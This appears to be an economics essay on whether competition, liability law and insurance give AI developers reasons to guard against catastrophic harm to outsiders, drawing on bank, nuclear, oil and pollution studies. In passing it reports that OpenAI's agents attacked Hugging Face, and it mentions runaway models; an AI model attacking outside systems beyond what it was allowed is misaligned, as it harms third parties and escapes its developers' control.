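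Together, the bank studies support the idea that owners take fewer risks when they have more to lose. They give much weaker support to the claim that concentrated industries are safe, because concentration also changes what customers do.

### How a bank differs from an AI developer

Banking is a closer comparison to AI than air travel is, because so much of the damage falls on outsiders. Hellmann and colleagues cite an estimate that the American savings and loan crisis caused $180 billion in losses, or 3.2 percent of GDP. Banking crises in other countries have cost up to 40 percent of GDP. Taxpayers who had never dealt with the failed banks paid for much of these losses, and banking crises often damage the rest of the economy.

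The borrowers in Boyd and de Nicoló's argument have no obvious counterpart in AI. If a developer charged more, its business customers might spend less on their own safeguards, but nobody has shown that this happens. The charter-value argument needs fewer steps, because it only requires that a catastrophe would destroy profits the owners expect to receive.

That requirement may not hold for AI developers. In the bank model, a failed gamble always ends the bank, because a regulator inspects its books and revokes its charter. No comparable regulator closes an AI developer after an accident. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly half in the quarter when its agents attacked Hugging Face. A developer that expects to survive an accident has only part of its value at stake.

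Banks also have deposit insurance, unlike AI developers. A reckless bank can keep attracting money because the insurance protects its depositors from losses, whereas an AI developer's investors can lose everything. Hellmann and colleagues report that their main results also hold without insurance, so this difference matters less than it seems.

The largest difference is the size of the possible loss. A bank can lose only the money it has invested, and a government can reimburse depositors afterwards. Suppose a bank has $8 billion of its owners' capital and a charter worth $4 billion, and it loses $20 billion on bad loans. The owners lose their capital and the charter, $12 billion in all, and the deposit insurer pays the remaining $12 billion of loan losses. Leaving aside damage to the wider economy, the internalized share is one half. Doubling the charter value would raise it to 57 percent.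 At shares that high, a bank's self-interest is a fair guide to the public's interest, and a regulator can close much of the gap by requiring more capital.

### How much of a catastrophe the owners bear

The most that a developer's owners can lose as owners is the value of their shares. For OpenAI that was $1.25 trillion at its latest funding round, somewhat less than the $1.4 trillion it was reportedly seeking in September 2026. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, according to Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*. A million deaths would then cost $10 trillion, and the internalized share would be

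1.25 / (1.25 + 10) = 11.1 percent.

(At a valuation of $1.4 trillion it would be 12.3 percent.) The table assumes that the catastrophe makes the shares worthless and that the victims receive nothing from the firm. It also gives figures for a firm five times as valuable.

| Deaths | Harm to outsiders | Internalized share, firm worth $1.25 trillion | Internalized share, firm worth $6.25 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
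| 10,000 | $100 billion | 93% | 98% |
| 1 million | $10 trillion | 11% | 38% |
| 8 billion | $80,000 trillion | 0.0016% | 0.0078% |

The first row may overstate the owners' incentive, since a developer might well survive an accident that killed 10,000 people. If the accident would destroy the firm, its owners have nearly as strong a reason to prevent it as society does. Their reason to prevent human extinction is tiny compared with society's, and making the firm five times as valuable barely changes that. The last row applies an American value to every life in the world, which some economists would consider too high. At $1 million per life, the smaller firm's share would still be only 0.016 percent.

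An AI developer's owners would bear only a small share of the loss from extinction, but that share is still a lot of money. Cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth $12.5 billion to them, assuming no rival would cause the same catastrophe anyway. So AI developers have the same motive that restrains banks, and it is stronger for more valuable developers.

Few single precautions would lower the chance of extinction by a full percentage point, though. Suppose one costs $1 billion and lowers it by 1 in 10,000. That reduction is worth $125 million to the smaller firm's owners and $625 million to the larger firm's owners, so neither firm takes the precaution. The reduction is worth $340 billion to the 340 million people of the United States alone. The larger firm's extra value changes its decision about a precaution this effective only if the precaution costs between $125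 million and $625 million.

The comparison with banks may also make AI developers look more cautious than they are. In the example above, the reward for gambling stayed at $10 million while the bank's future profits changed. For an AI developer, the reward may grow with the firm. Suppose that skipping a set of tests would bring a release forward and add 2 percent to the firm's value, at a 1 percent risk of a catastrophe that destroys it. The smaller firm would gain about $25 billion against an expected loss of $12.5 billion, and the larger would gain about $125 billion against an expected loss of $62.5 billion, so both would skip the tests. Applying the charter-value result to AI therefore requires checking whether the reward for taking risks stays the same as profits rise.

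### What everyone together would pay

Jones asked how much society should spend to prevent an AI catastrophe. He starts by calculating that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per head. For 340 million Americans, that comes to $34 trillion, about 2,700 times what the same reduction in risk is worth to OpenAI's owners. The total counts only people alive today.

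To turn that into a budget, Jones also has to assume how much spending would reduce the risk. In his baseline case, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction at the end of a decade. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He concludes that the United States should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year. When he varied the assumptions across 10 million simulations, the best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. In 33.1 percent of the simulations, the best amount was zero, usually because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it.

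The 15.8 percent is hard to reconcile with the $10 million at which Jones's model values a life. Over ten years it would cost about $134,000 per person and, in the model, lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, an average of about $40 million for each life saved. The discrepancy appears to arise because the model measures the value of a life in years of consumption but measures spending in ten-year periods. With matching units, the first dollar spent in the baseline case would bring about 40 cents of benefit, so the best amount to spend would be zero. Spending would become worthwhile again if the risk were a few times higher, if money were more effective, or if society also counted a future generation as large as the present one, which Jones treats as tripling the value at stake.

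So Jones's percentages are a poor target for policy, but the figure of $100,000 per person doesn't depend on them. If the people in his model are entirely selfish and would still pay a great deal to reduce the risk, why wouldn't selfish owners do the same?

In the model, everyone pays at once, and 340 million contributions together noticeably reduce the risk. A developer's owners can reduce the risk directly, but if they do, they pay the whole cost of the precaution and everyone else gets nearly all of the benefit.

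### Whether spare money buys safety

Companies with large future profits to lose usually also have money to spend on safety, but not always. A young company may have a promising drug but almost no cash, while an old company in a dying industry may have plenty of cash but few future profits to lose. If a study finds that companies like the first are careful, fear of loss is the likelier explanation. If it finds that companies like the second are careful, the likelier explanation is that they have money to spend. A study that records only last year's profit, as Rose's did, can't make this comparison.

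A shortage of money rarely explains convincingly why a large AI developer hasn't done safety work. A $1 billion programme would cost less than 0.1 percent of OpenAI's value, and investors were putting billions into the company during the years when staff warned about its internal security. A smaller developer could be short of money. An investigator could ask which precautions its safety staff have requested, and whether managers refused them for lack of money or because they preferred to spend it elsewhere.

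A firm can always spend extra profit on something other than safety. If another dollar spent on computing power brings in $1.50 and one spent on safety saves 90 cents, a richer firm will buy more computing power. That could even increase the danger by producing more capable models sooner.

The result changes if someone with authority wants safety for its own sake. Suppose a founder will give up 5 percent of profits for precautions that bring the firm nothing. She spends $50 million a year on them if annual profits are $1 billion, and $1 billion if profits are $20 billion. A second founder who doesn't value safety for its own sake spends nothing on such precautions at either profit level. Here, concentration magnifies the effect of what the people in charge already want, which an industry average can't predict.

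### People who value their own lives

Owners and staff would die in an extinction too, so they might want safety even if they cared nothing for strangers. But counting their lives adds little to the firm's total loss. If 5,000 people own or work for a developer and each life is valued at $10 million, their lives add $50 billion, or 4 percent, to the $1.25 trillion that they and other investors could lose.

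Fear of death can give an individual a stronger reason to object to extinction risk than her shares do. If the chance of extinction rises by one percentage point, an engineer with $2 million in shares loses $20,000 of wealth on average. Counting her life at the usual figure of $10 million adds another $100,000, five times as much. Whether her objection changes anything depends on who makes the decision. A founder with $20 billion in shares would lose $200 million of wealth on average from the same increase, so even if he values his life at several times the usual figure, it adds little to his financial motive.

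Wanting to live can also be a reason to hurry. In earlier work, Jones found that people might reasonably accept fairly large risks from AI if it also reduced mortality. Suppose advanced AI would end death from disease, and a firm employs a 65-year-old executive with a 1.5 percent chance of dying of disease this year and a 30-year-old engineer with a 0.1 percent chance. If they care only about surviving, the executive would accept up to a 1.5 percent risk of extinction to have the technology a year sooner, while the engineer would accept only up to 0.1 percent. They could therefore disagree about whether to delay a release, even though both want to live.

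### Firms with nothing left to lose

A firm close to bankruptcy has little charter value and little money, so neither reason for expecting a profitable firm to be careful applies to it. Some banks in this position engage in what economists call "gambling on resurrection". They take a large risk because success would save them and failure would cost the owners nothing more.

Suppose an AI developer owes its lenders $20 billion and is on course to be worth only $15 billion, which would leave its owners with nothing. If it releases a system before testing is finished, there is a 20 percent chance that the firm will be worth $40 billion and an 80 percent chance that it will be worthless. On average, the early release reduces the firm's value from $15 billion to $8 billion. The owners are still better off releasing early, because it gives them a 20 percent chance of keeping $20 billion after repaying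 the debt. A 1 percent chance that the system kills a million people doesn't change their calculation much, because in that case they lose only shares that would have been worthless without the early release.

Trout lists financial distress among the conditions that distort how much care a firm takes, because its budget is tight or it wants to survive. *Abatement, Care, and Compliance by Firms in Financial Distress* (Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, 2017) examines such firms. Managers who would lose their jobs in a bankruptcy may be anxious to avoid any accident that could cause one. But they may also cut a precaution that costs money this month if the accident it prevents probably won't happen this year. A study of struggling firms should therefore report which precautions they cut and how soon the resulting accidents would have cost them money.

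OpenAI still loses money, so its charter value consists of profits that investors expect years from now. If investors stopped expecting those profits, the share price would fall and the company would find it harder to raise money, but it would already have built its most capable models.

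## Check whether courts and insurers charge the firm for the harm

Outsiders harmed by a firm can't punish it by buying elsewhere, because they aren't its customers, but they can sue it. Polluters' market value fell by about as much as their fines and clean-up bills, which suggests that the law was disciplining them and customers were not. In the earlier algebra, each dollar of damages a firm pays moves from *H*, the uncompensated harm to outsiders, to *L*, the firm's own loss. If courts made the firm pay for all of the harm, it would weigh an accident as society does, even if no customer reacted.

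A firm will pay for the harm it causes only if victims can prove who harmed them and the firm has the money. If victims of a $1 billion accident could prove their case only one time in four, the firm would expect to pay $250 million. Trout concedes that liability always works poorly for harm that is thinly spread, appears decades later or has no clear chain of causes. After an attack with an engineered pathogen, investigators might never learn which AI model had helped the attacker, or whether any had.

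### When the firm can't pay

Even with perfect proof that it caused the harm, a firm can't lose more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gave the first formal analysis of how this limit affects safety. One example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't, and may then spend too little on running it safely.

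Suppose a firm with $100 million in assets has a 4 in 100 chance each year of an accident that would cost outsiders $1 billion. It can buy up to four precautions, and each lowers the chance by 1 in 100.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Expected harm it prevents | Expected saving to the firm | Does the firm buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0.5 million | $10 million | $1 million | Yes |
| Second | $2 million | $10 million | $1 million | No |
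| Third | $8 million | $10 million | $1 million | No |
| Fourth | $15 million | $10 million | $1 million | No |

The first three precautions are worth their cost to society, but the firm buys only the first. The firm pays for only a tenth of the harm it causes, so it buys a precaution only if each dollar spent prevents at least ten dollars of harm.

The table assumes *strict liability*, under which a firm pays for any accident it causes. Under a *negligence* rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell shows that negligence makes the problem less severe, because a firm that takes enough care escapes liability. Suppose the law requires the first three precautions. A firm would comply once its assets reached $400 million, whereas under strict liability it wouldn't buy the third precaution until they reached $800 million. The firm with $100 million would still choose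 to be negligent, because complying costs it $10.5 million a year, while buying only the first precaution costs $0.5 million plus $3 million in expected damages.

This advantage of negligence depends on a court knowing what proper care is. According to Trout, courts in practice tend to compare a firm with the rest of its industry. If no AI developer takes a certain precaution, a developer that skips it may not be negligent.

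Insurance could make the firm take the missing $900 million into account, but only if the law requires the firm to buy it. With no precautions in place, full cover would cost at least $40 million a year, and nine-tenths of that would pay for damages the firm could otherwise escape through bankruptcy, so the firm won't buy it voluntarily.

Compulsory liability insurance can then make the firm more careful or less careful. If the insurer can check the firm's precautions, it will cut the premium by $10 million for each one, so the firm buys the first three. If the insurer can't check, the premium is the same whatever the firm does, and the firm doesn't buy even the first precaution, which it would have bought without insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) draws this distinction and adds that such requirements may also shut out firms with few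 assets whose work is worth doing.

### Evidence that firms avoid the bill

A company can shield its assets from lawsuits by moving its most dangerous work into a small separate firm. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, looked for evidence of this by comparing US industries that exposed workers to different levels of long-term hazard. They estimated that attempts to avoid liability raised the number of small corporations by about 20 percent between 1967 and 1980. Hazardous industries may have gained small firms for other reasons, so the estimate depends on how well the comparison accounts for those reasons.

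*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) tests this more cleanly. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled, in *United States v. Bestfoods*, that a parent company doesn't have to pay for a subsidiary's pollution merely because it owns and controls the subsidiary. Courts in some parts of the country had previously held parents liable more readily, so the ruling gave new protection to some companies and changed little for others. Toxic emissions from the newly protected companies' subsidiaries rose by 5 to 9 percent relative to the rest. These subsidiaries seem to have spent less on equipment that reduces pollution, and their production didn't increase.

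*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) examines what happened when Texas made it harder for oil and gas producers to escape liability. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, a 2001 law required producers to buy private insurance for damage beyond what their own assets could cover, and insurers charged more to those with weak finances or poor safety records. Small firms' environmental records improved substantially, and they produced less. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records, and the rest was high-cost production that may have done more harm than good. An earlier working paper from the same project estimated that about 6 percent of producers left the industry immediately.

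The bond requirement worked even though the bonds covered far less than the full clean-up cost. Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* explains that the size of a company's bond depends on how many wells it has. When oil prices slumped, a wave of bankruptcies left taxpayers with wells to plug. *Fueling Failure*, from the advocacy group Public Citizen, examined large oil and gas bankruptcies from 2018 to 2020. It found that the drillers had bought $281 million of bonds, about 18 percent of the $1.6 billion they estimated for their own environmental liabilities. An outside estimate put the possible clean-up cost at $10.3 billion.

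Boomhower found that Texas's insurance requirement reduced both the number of small producers and the amount of pollution after 2001. A researcher studying competition and safety who knew only about those two changes might wrongly conclude that concentration had made drilling cleaner. Letting the large firms merge without the requirement might have done nothing for the environment.

### Large and small AI developers

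Liability does give one respectable argument for concentration in AI, because a large developer can pay for accidents that would bankrupt a small one. The table shows the most courts could collect from each of two developers if it could turn its whole value into cash.

| Harm to outsiders | Share paid by a developer worth $5 billion | Share paid by a developer worth $1.25 trillion |
|---|---|---|
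| $1 billion | 100% | 100% |
| $20 billion | 25% | 100% |
| $100 billion | 5% | 100% |
| $10 trillion | 0.05% | 12.5% |

The assumption is generous because, as Trout points out, much of what an AI start-up owns is software, reputation and its employees' knowledge. California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a rival, so a developer facing ruin could lose much of its value before its victims reached court.

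Liability also adds nothing to a loss the owners would have suffered anyway. If an accident that killed a million people would make a developer's shares worthless, its owners would lose their whole investment with or without a lawsuit. Liability changes the owners' incentives most for accidents the firm would otherwise survive. OpenAI might keep most of its customers after an accident that did $100 billion of damage, so its loss would be modest unless a court made it pay the $100 billion.

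The gain from merging developers depends on how large they already are. Ten developers worth $5 billion each could each pay a quarter of a $20 billion claim, while one worth $50 billion could pay all of it. Merging two developers brings no such gain if each can already pay the full claim, or if courts don't award the damages.

The Texas result applies less easily to AI. A small company's oil well can leak as badly as a large company's, and the larger Texan firms had cleaner records to begin with. In AI, the most capable models come mainly from the largest developers, so an insurance requirement that drove small firms out might remove little of the catastrophic risk. A small firm can still do serious damage if it adapts a powerful model released by someone else, or if a large developer hires it to do the risky work. Anyone assessing a developer's liability should therefore find out which legal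 entity trains and runs the model, and what that entity owns. Ringleb and Wiggins's work on small corporations and Akey and Appel's on subsidiaries suggest that this entity may not be the company named on the product.

### What "uninsurable" means

People often call catastrophic AI risk uninsurable, which can mean that insurers don't want to cover it, that they couldn't pay the claims, or that nobody would be left to make a claim. These problems call for different remedies.

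Insurers look for several conditions before they offer cover. Trout takes his list from a guide for American insurance regulators.

| Condition | House fires | AI accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Many similar risks that don't fail together | Millions of houses, mostly far apart | A few large developers, and many customers relying on the same models |
| Losses are accidental | Usually | Yes for accidents, no for a developer's own deliberate wrongdoing |
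| Time, place, cause and amount are clear | Usually | Clear when software fails, often unclear when a model helps an attacker |
| Insurers can calculate the chance of loss | Decades of records | Very few records |
| Premiums are affordable | Yes | Possibly, for limited amounts |

If the first condition fails, the risk is expensive to insure even if the average loss stays the same. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of a $10 million claim. If the failures are independent, the insurer expects ten claims a year, totaling $100 million, and a year with more than 20 claims will come less than once in 500 years. If all 1,000 customers instead use the same AI model, and it has a 1 percent yearly chance of failing for all of them at once, the insurer still pays $100 million a year on average. But it pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in about one year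 in 100, so it needs $10 billion in reserve.

A risk that fails a condition for insurability can still be insured, since insurability depends heavily on what insurers are willing to try. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. They then dropped terrorism coverage or raised prices so steeply that Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid over 275 times as much per dollar of coverage. Private terrorism coverage returned with government support, although nobody had learned to predict attacks.

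Trout makes a rough estimate of insurers' ability to pay, the second meaning. The largest single policies he found, for airlines and nuclear operators, pay out in the low billions of dollars. Some companies hold several policies, and he estimates that any one firm can buy at most about $20 billion of coverage. A $10 trillion catastrophe would cost about nine times the surplus capital of all American property and casualty insurers, which was about $1.1 trillion and also has to back their policies on houses, cars and factories.

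Trout then asks which developers could pay $20 billion without an insurer. Based on mid-2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. He thought several start-ups could not, and was unsure about OpenAI, then valued at $300 billion. At OpenAI's latest valuation of $1.25 trillion, $20 billion is 1.6 percent of the company's value, but it would probably have to raise the cash from investors just after a disaster.

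He concludes that inability to pay damages is not the main thing distorting the largest developers' decisions. That is right for a $20 billion accident, a size he chose because insurers could cover it. But neither the developers nor the insurance industry could pay for a $10 trillion accident. A government could pay for part of such a loss by borrowing against future taxes, as it does after wars.

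Extinction is uninsurable in the third sense, but a government could still charge a developer each year for creating the risk. Trout treats such a premium as a tax on an externality, because its purpose would be to discourage the risk and no one would ever file a claim.

### How nuclear operators share the cost

The United States has an insurance system for nuclear accidents, which are rare and mainly harm people outside the firm. In the 1950s, electricity companies wouldn't build nuclear plants without insurance, and insurers wouldn't offer enough of it. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which it last extended in 2024, to the end of 2065. The Act directs claims for an accident to the plant's operator, whoever was at fault, and sets up layers of funding to pay them.

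- **Private insurance.** Since January 2024, the operator of a large reactor site has had to carry $500 million of cover.
- **The other operators.** If claims exceed that, every large reactor in the country owes up to about $158 million for the accident, plus a 5 percent surcharge if needed. No reactor has to pay more than about $25 million of this in a year. With about 95 reactors, this layer comes to nearly $16 billion.
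- **Congress.** Above the combined limit the operators owe nothing more. Congress has promised to consider what further compensation is needed, but it hasn't set aside money for it.

If a U.S. nuclear accident cost $30 billion, insurers would pay $0.5 billion, reactor operators would pay nearly $16 billion over several years, and Congress or the victims would have to cover the remaining $14 billion or so. The operators have never had to contribute. Insurers paid about $71 million after Three Mile Island, the worst American accident. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan has passed 10 trillion yen, several times what American insurers and operators together would pay.

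The Act does more for victims than for caution. If the company that caused the $30 billion accident owned one reactor, its contribution to the second layer would be about half of 1 percent of the damage, the same as that of a company a thousand miles away with a perfect record. It would also lose its reactor, which gives it a strong reason for care that has nothing to do with Price-Anderson. (The shared bill does give operators another reason to watch each other, as they already did through the institute they founded after Three Mile Island.)

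By contrast, American Nuclear Insurers, the pool of insurance companies that provides the private layer, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more where it finds problems. Its ratings tend to agree with the government regulator's. Trout also describes a 1981 study that used insurers' premiums to estimate the accident rate they seemed to expect, which was one case of serious core damage in about 400 years of running a reactor. The leading official report had estimated one in 20,000 years. Later analysis of actual incidents put the rate closer to the insurers' figure.

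This is some evidence that insurers could price AI risk with few past losses to go on, but it is only one case. Insurers add a margin for uncertainty and profit, so their premiums always imply a higher chance of an accident than they believe there is. In 1981 that error happened to be in the right direction. Those insurers could also send engineers to examine the pumps and valves that would fail in an accident, whereas nobody knows what the equivalent parts of a large AI model are.

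AI developers could copy the second layer. If five developers each promised to pay up to $20 billion after an accident at any one of them, victims could claim up to $100 billion, and each developer could lose up to $20 billion if a rival had an accident. But a disaster that turned the public against AI would cut the value of all five developers, leaving them less able to pay when victims needed the money.

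### AI insurance in 2026

No such system exists for AI. According to Trout, brokers generally expect ordinary business policies to cover the failures seen so far, such as a chatbot's false statements or a copyright violation. Most of these policies never mention AI, so the cover comes from general wording that insurers wrote for other risks. Insurers call this "silent AI". Almost all policies exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limit what the insurer pays for any one error. Several of these exclusions and limits would apply to a catastrophe.

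Insurers have begun to remove "silent" cover for AI, which exists when a policy neither includes nor excludes it explicitly. Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, released optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley were asking regulators to let them exclude AI liabilities from some policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet.

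New policies are filling part of the gap. Insurers at Lloyd's of London back cover from the start-up Armilla for businesses whose AI tools perform badly, and Trout's employer sells insurance for AI agents. Most of this protects companies that use AI, or their clients. The market is growing for accidents in the left-hand column of Trout's table, where customers already put pressure on developers. There is little sign of a market for accidents in the same box as oil spills and runaway models.

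Developers have some insurance. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of coverage for new AI risks, though another person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is 1.5 percent of what Trout thinks a single firm could buy. Alphabet and Microsoft also own *captives*, insurance companies that cover only their parent. A captive can smooth a firm's finances, but the parent still bears the loss, and no outsider examines the parent's precautions.

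Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few might cover a developer's catastrophic risks up to a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit. Cyber insurance normally costs 0.05 to 0.5 percent of the limit. He doubts that anyone would sell cover much beyond $500 million without government intervention.

Neither California's nor New York's law on frontier AI requires developers to carry insurance or sets up compensation for victims. California's law, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar aims. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and OpenAI takes in that much revenue every 11 minutes. Ordinary lawsuits are still possible, and California's attorney general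 has brought a public nuisance case against OpenAI, but no court has yet decided what a developer owes third parties after a large accident.

### Charging for near misses

If victims can't collect after a catastrophe, a court could make the firm pay for the risk beforehand. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages for that risk when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse.

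Suppose a developer releases a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm that no court could make it pay for. The expected harm is $1 billion. The model also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a related accident that costs $100 million. If a court would add $10 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, the developer faces $1 billion in expected punitive damages when it releases the model. This equals the expected harm from the catastrophe, so the developer has the right incentive even though it would never pay for the catastrophe itself.

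This is an ingenious answer to the judgment-proof problem, but it runs into trouble at several points.

The developer could prevent the smaller accident without preventing the catastrophe. If a cheap patch cut the chance of the smaller accident to 1 in 100 but did not reduce the larger danger, the expected charge would fall from $1 billion to $100 million, and the world would be hardly any safer. Weil would scale the damages according to how much the precautions against the smaller harm also reduce the larger risk. That is the right principle, but to apply it a court would have to judge a technical relationship that researchers still dispute.

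The court would also need an estimate of the risk, which the example puts at 1 in 10,000. If one expert witness says 1 in 1,000 and another says 1 in 100,000, the proper award could be anywhere from $1 billion to $100 billion. Under current American law, an award of any of these amounts might not survive an appeal. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has suggested that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation, whereas in the example they are a hundred times the compensation. A legislature could change the requirement of malice or recklessness, but the limit on the ratio rests on the Constitution.

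Small developers would go bankrupt, so for them the proposal needs compulsory insurance, which Weil also supports. A charge of $10 billion, like the threat of losing customers, also gives any developer a reason to hide its near misses. Weil's proposal would therefore work best alongside inspections or a duty to report incidents, with penalties much larger than California's.

### A compulsory insurer, and its critics

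Trout would instead require the few most advanced developers to insure against named catastrophic risks. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer, and the developer's own insurance subsidiary (a captive) wouldn't count. No insurer would willingly sell that much, so he suggests that governments encourage developers to form a *mutual*, an insurance company that its customers own. Governments would threaten to make commercial insurers provide the cover jointly if the developers didn't form one.

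Trout argues that requiring firms to carry $2 billion of insurance could make them more careful even if they could pay $20 billion, because inability to pay isn't the only reason for carelessness. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. A yearly premium might get more attention than a remote loss. The insurer could also fund safety research that no developer would fund alone because rivals would copy the results, and it could refuse to cover a developer that failed an inspection.

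The premium could give a developer a stronger incentive to reduce risk than the loss it covers. If a developer has a 1 in 200 chance each year of an accident that would use up the $2 billion, its expected loss is $10 million a year. The premium would be $200 million at the top of Trout's price range. A precaution that halved the risk would save an uninsured developer $5 million a year in expected losses, and would save an insured developer $100 million if the insurer halved the premium in response.

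Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that insurers will struggle to tell a careful AI company from a careless one. They draw on the record of cyber insurance, where insurers tend to set prices by things they can check easily, such as a client's size and industry, and protect themselves with exclusions. If AI insurers do the same, a developer would not get a lower premium for being careful. With another colleague, Schwarcz and Wolff have also described how lawyers handling data breaches discourage written reports that a court might later see, which leaves insurers with less to learn from.

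Trout accepts much of this. He replies that an insurer that can't price a precaution can still make it a condition of cover, as cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication. He also argues that charging by size would discourage developers from deploying risky systems as widely, even if it didn't make each system safer. The second reply is weaker for catastrophic risk, because a model in a laboratory may be as dangerous as one with a million users.

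Evidence from other industries suggests that insurers can improve safety when they can observe risks and price them. When one American state replaced its public fund for leaking underground fuel tanks with private insurance, leaks fell by more than 20 percent, according to Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011). Private insurers could see a tank's age and construction and charge accordingly. Developers' internal safety work is much harder to see from outside, which is why Trout hopes that a mutual insurer could borrow their engineers. One worry is that those engineers would be judging their own employers and direct rivals. Trout also notes that an insurer with no competitors may prefer low industry standards if courts use those standards to decide who was negligent, and he favours strict liability partly for this reason.

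An insurer with a $2 billion policy limit also loses the same amount whether the victims lose $2 billion or $10 trillion, so it has no financial reason to pay for measures that would keep a large disaster from becoming a far larger one.

For losses above the limit, Trout has proposed that the government act as insurer and charge each developer according to its risk. Existing American programs are poor models for this. The second layer of the nuclear program charges careful and careless operators the same amount, and the terrorism program collects from insurers only after an attack, at a flat rate. The right charge for AI would also be very uncertain. A developer with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in harm should pay $100 million a year, but if the chance is 1 in 1,000, it should pay $10 billion. Trout suggests that prediction markets, where people bet on future events,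 might eventually help to set the figure, though he thinks they need considerable work first. They would be least useful for estimating the risk of human extinction, the largest loss, because nobody could collect on a bet that it would happen.

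## Use studies of industries that harm outsiders

Airline and hospital studies are poor evidence about AI catastrophes because passengers and patients can protect themselves by going elsewhere. Better evidence comes from studies that compare more and less competitive markets in industries that harm people who never deal with them. Such studies are scarcer, but they exist for factories and for the garages that test cars' emissions. Studies of nuclear plants and carmakers nearly meet both criteria.

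The Texas oil producers, polluting subsidiaries, chemical companies in Responsible Care and BP discussed in earlier sections all harmed outsiders. But in each case the law, a code of conduct or a firm's reputation varied, so these cases don't show what happens to outsiders when a market gains or loses competitors.

### A monopolist can pollute less by selling less

In *External Diseconomies, Corrective Taxes, and Market Structure* (1969), the economist James Buchanan pointed out that a monopolist may do less damage to outsiders than competing firms would. A monopolist sells less to keep its price high, and a factory that makes less paint usually releases less solvent.

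Suppose a tonne of a chemical costs $20 to make and does $30 of harm to the neighbours, and customers buy 100 − *P* tonnes at a price of *P* dollars. Competing firms push the price down to $20 and sell 80 tonnes. A monopolist makes the most profit by charging $60 and selling 40 tonnes. The best price for society is $50, the full cost including the harm, at which customers would buy 50 tonnes.

| | Tonnes sold | Harm to neighbours | Net benefit to society |
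|---|---|---|---|
| Competing firms | 80 | $2,400 | $800 |
| Monopolist | 40 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Competing firms, taxed $30 a tonne | 50 | $1,500 | $1,250 |
| Monopolist, taxed $30 a tonne | 25 | $750 | $938 |

The last column shows the chemical's value to customers minus production costs and the harm. Buchanan was mainly concerned with the bottom row. Economists often recommend taxing a polluter by the amount of harm it does, and in the competitive market this tax produces the best outcome for society. The monopolist was already selling too little, so the same tax makes society worse off.

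The monopolist in this example is no more careful than its rivals would be, since each tonne still does $30 of harm. Law and economics scholars call the amount of something a firm does its *activity level* and the precaution it takes while doing it its *care level*. Trout illustrates them with miles driven and how cautiously someone drives each mile. Total harm is the product of the two:

total harm = units of activity × harm per unit.

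A more competitive market may do better on one measure and worse on the other, so anyone using a pollution study needs to know which one it used.

### What factories release

Market structure may also affect how carefully factories control their pollution. *Market Structure and Pollution Control under Imperfect Surveillance* (Farber and Martin, 1986) examines this question. A regulator may be able to watch a few large firms more closely than many small ones. If so, concentration could help a factory's neighbours through both lower output and cleaner production. That reasoning would apply to AI only if someone were monitoring the developers.

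By contrast, *The effect of competition on toxic pollution releases* (Simon and Prince, 2016) found that more competition was associated with lower toxic releases. The study used five years of data on thousands of facilities in hundreds of industries. Each 0.01 fall in the concentration index (from 0.25 to 0.24, for example) was associated with a fall of nearly 2 percent in a facility's toxic releases.

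Total pollution can rise even if each facility pollutes less. If an industry goes from four equal firms with one factory each to five, the index falls five points, from 0.25 to 0.20. At a 2 percent reduction per point, each factory would release about 10 percent less. But five factories at 90 percent of the original level would pollute as much as 4.5 of the original factories, so total pollution would rise by about 12 percent. Simon and Prince checked total pollution and found no evidence that competition raised it, which is reassuring but weaker than evidence that it fell.

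They found suggestive evidence that facilities both produced less and did more to control their pollution. They found no evidence that customers' dislike of pollution, changes in regulation or newcomers' technology explained the result. So competition may have made firms more careful toward outsiders without any pressure from customers, but nobody has shown why. Perhaps firms that have to cut costs waste less material, so less of it ends up in the river. An AI developer that wastes less computing power also saves money, but this doesn't make its models safer, and the developer may spend the savings on training a more capable one.

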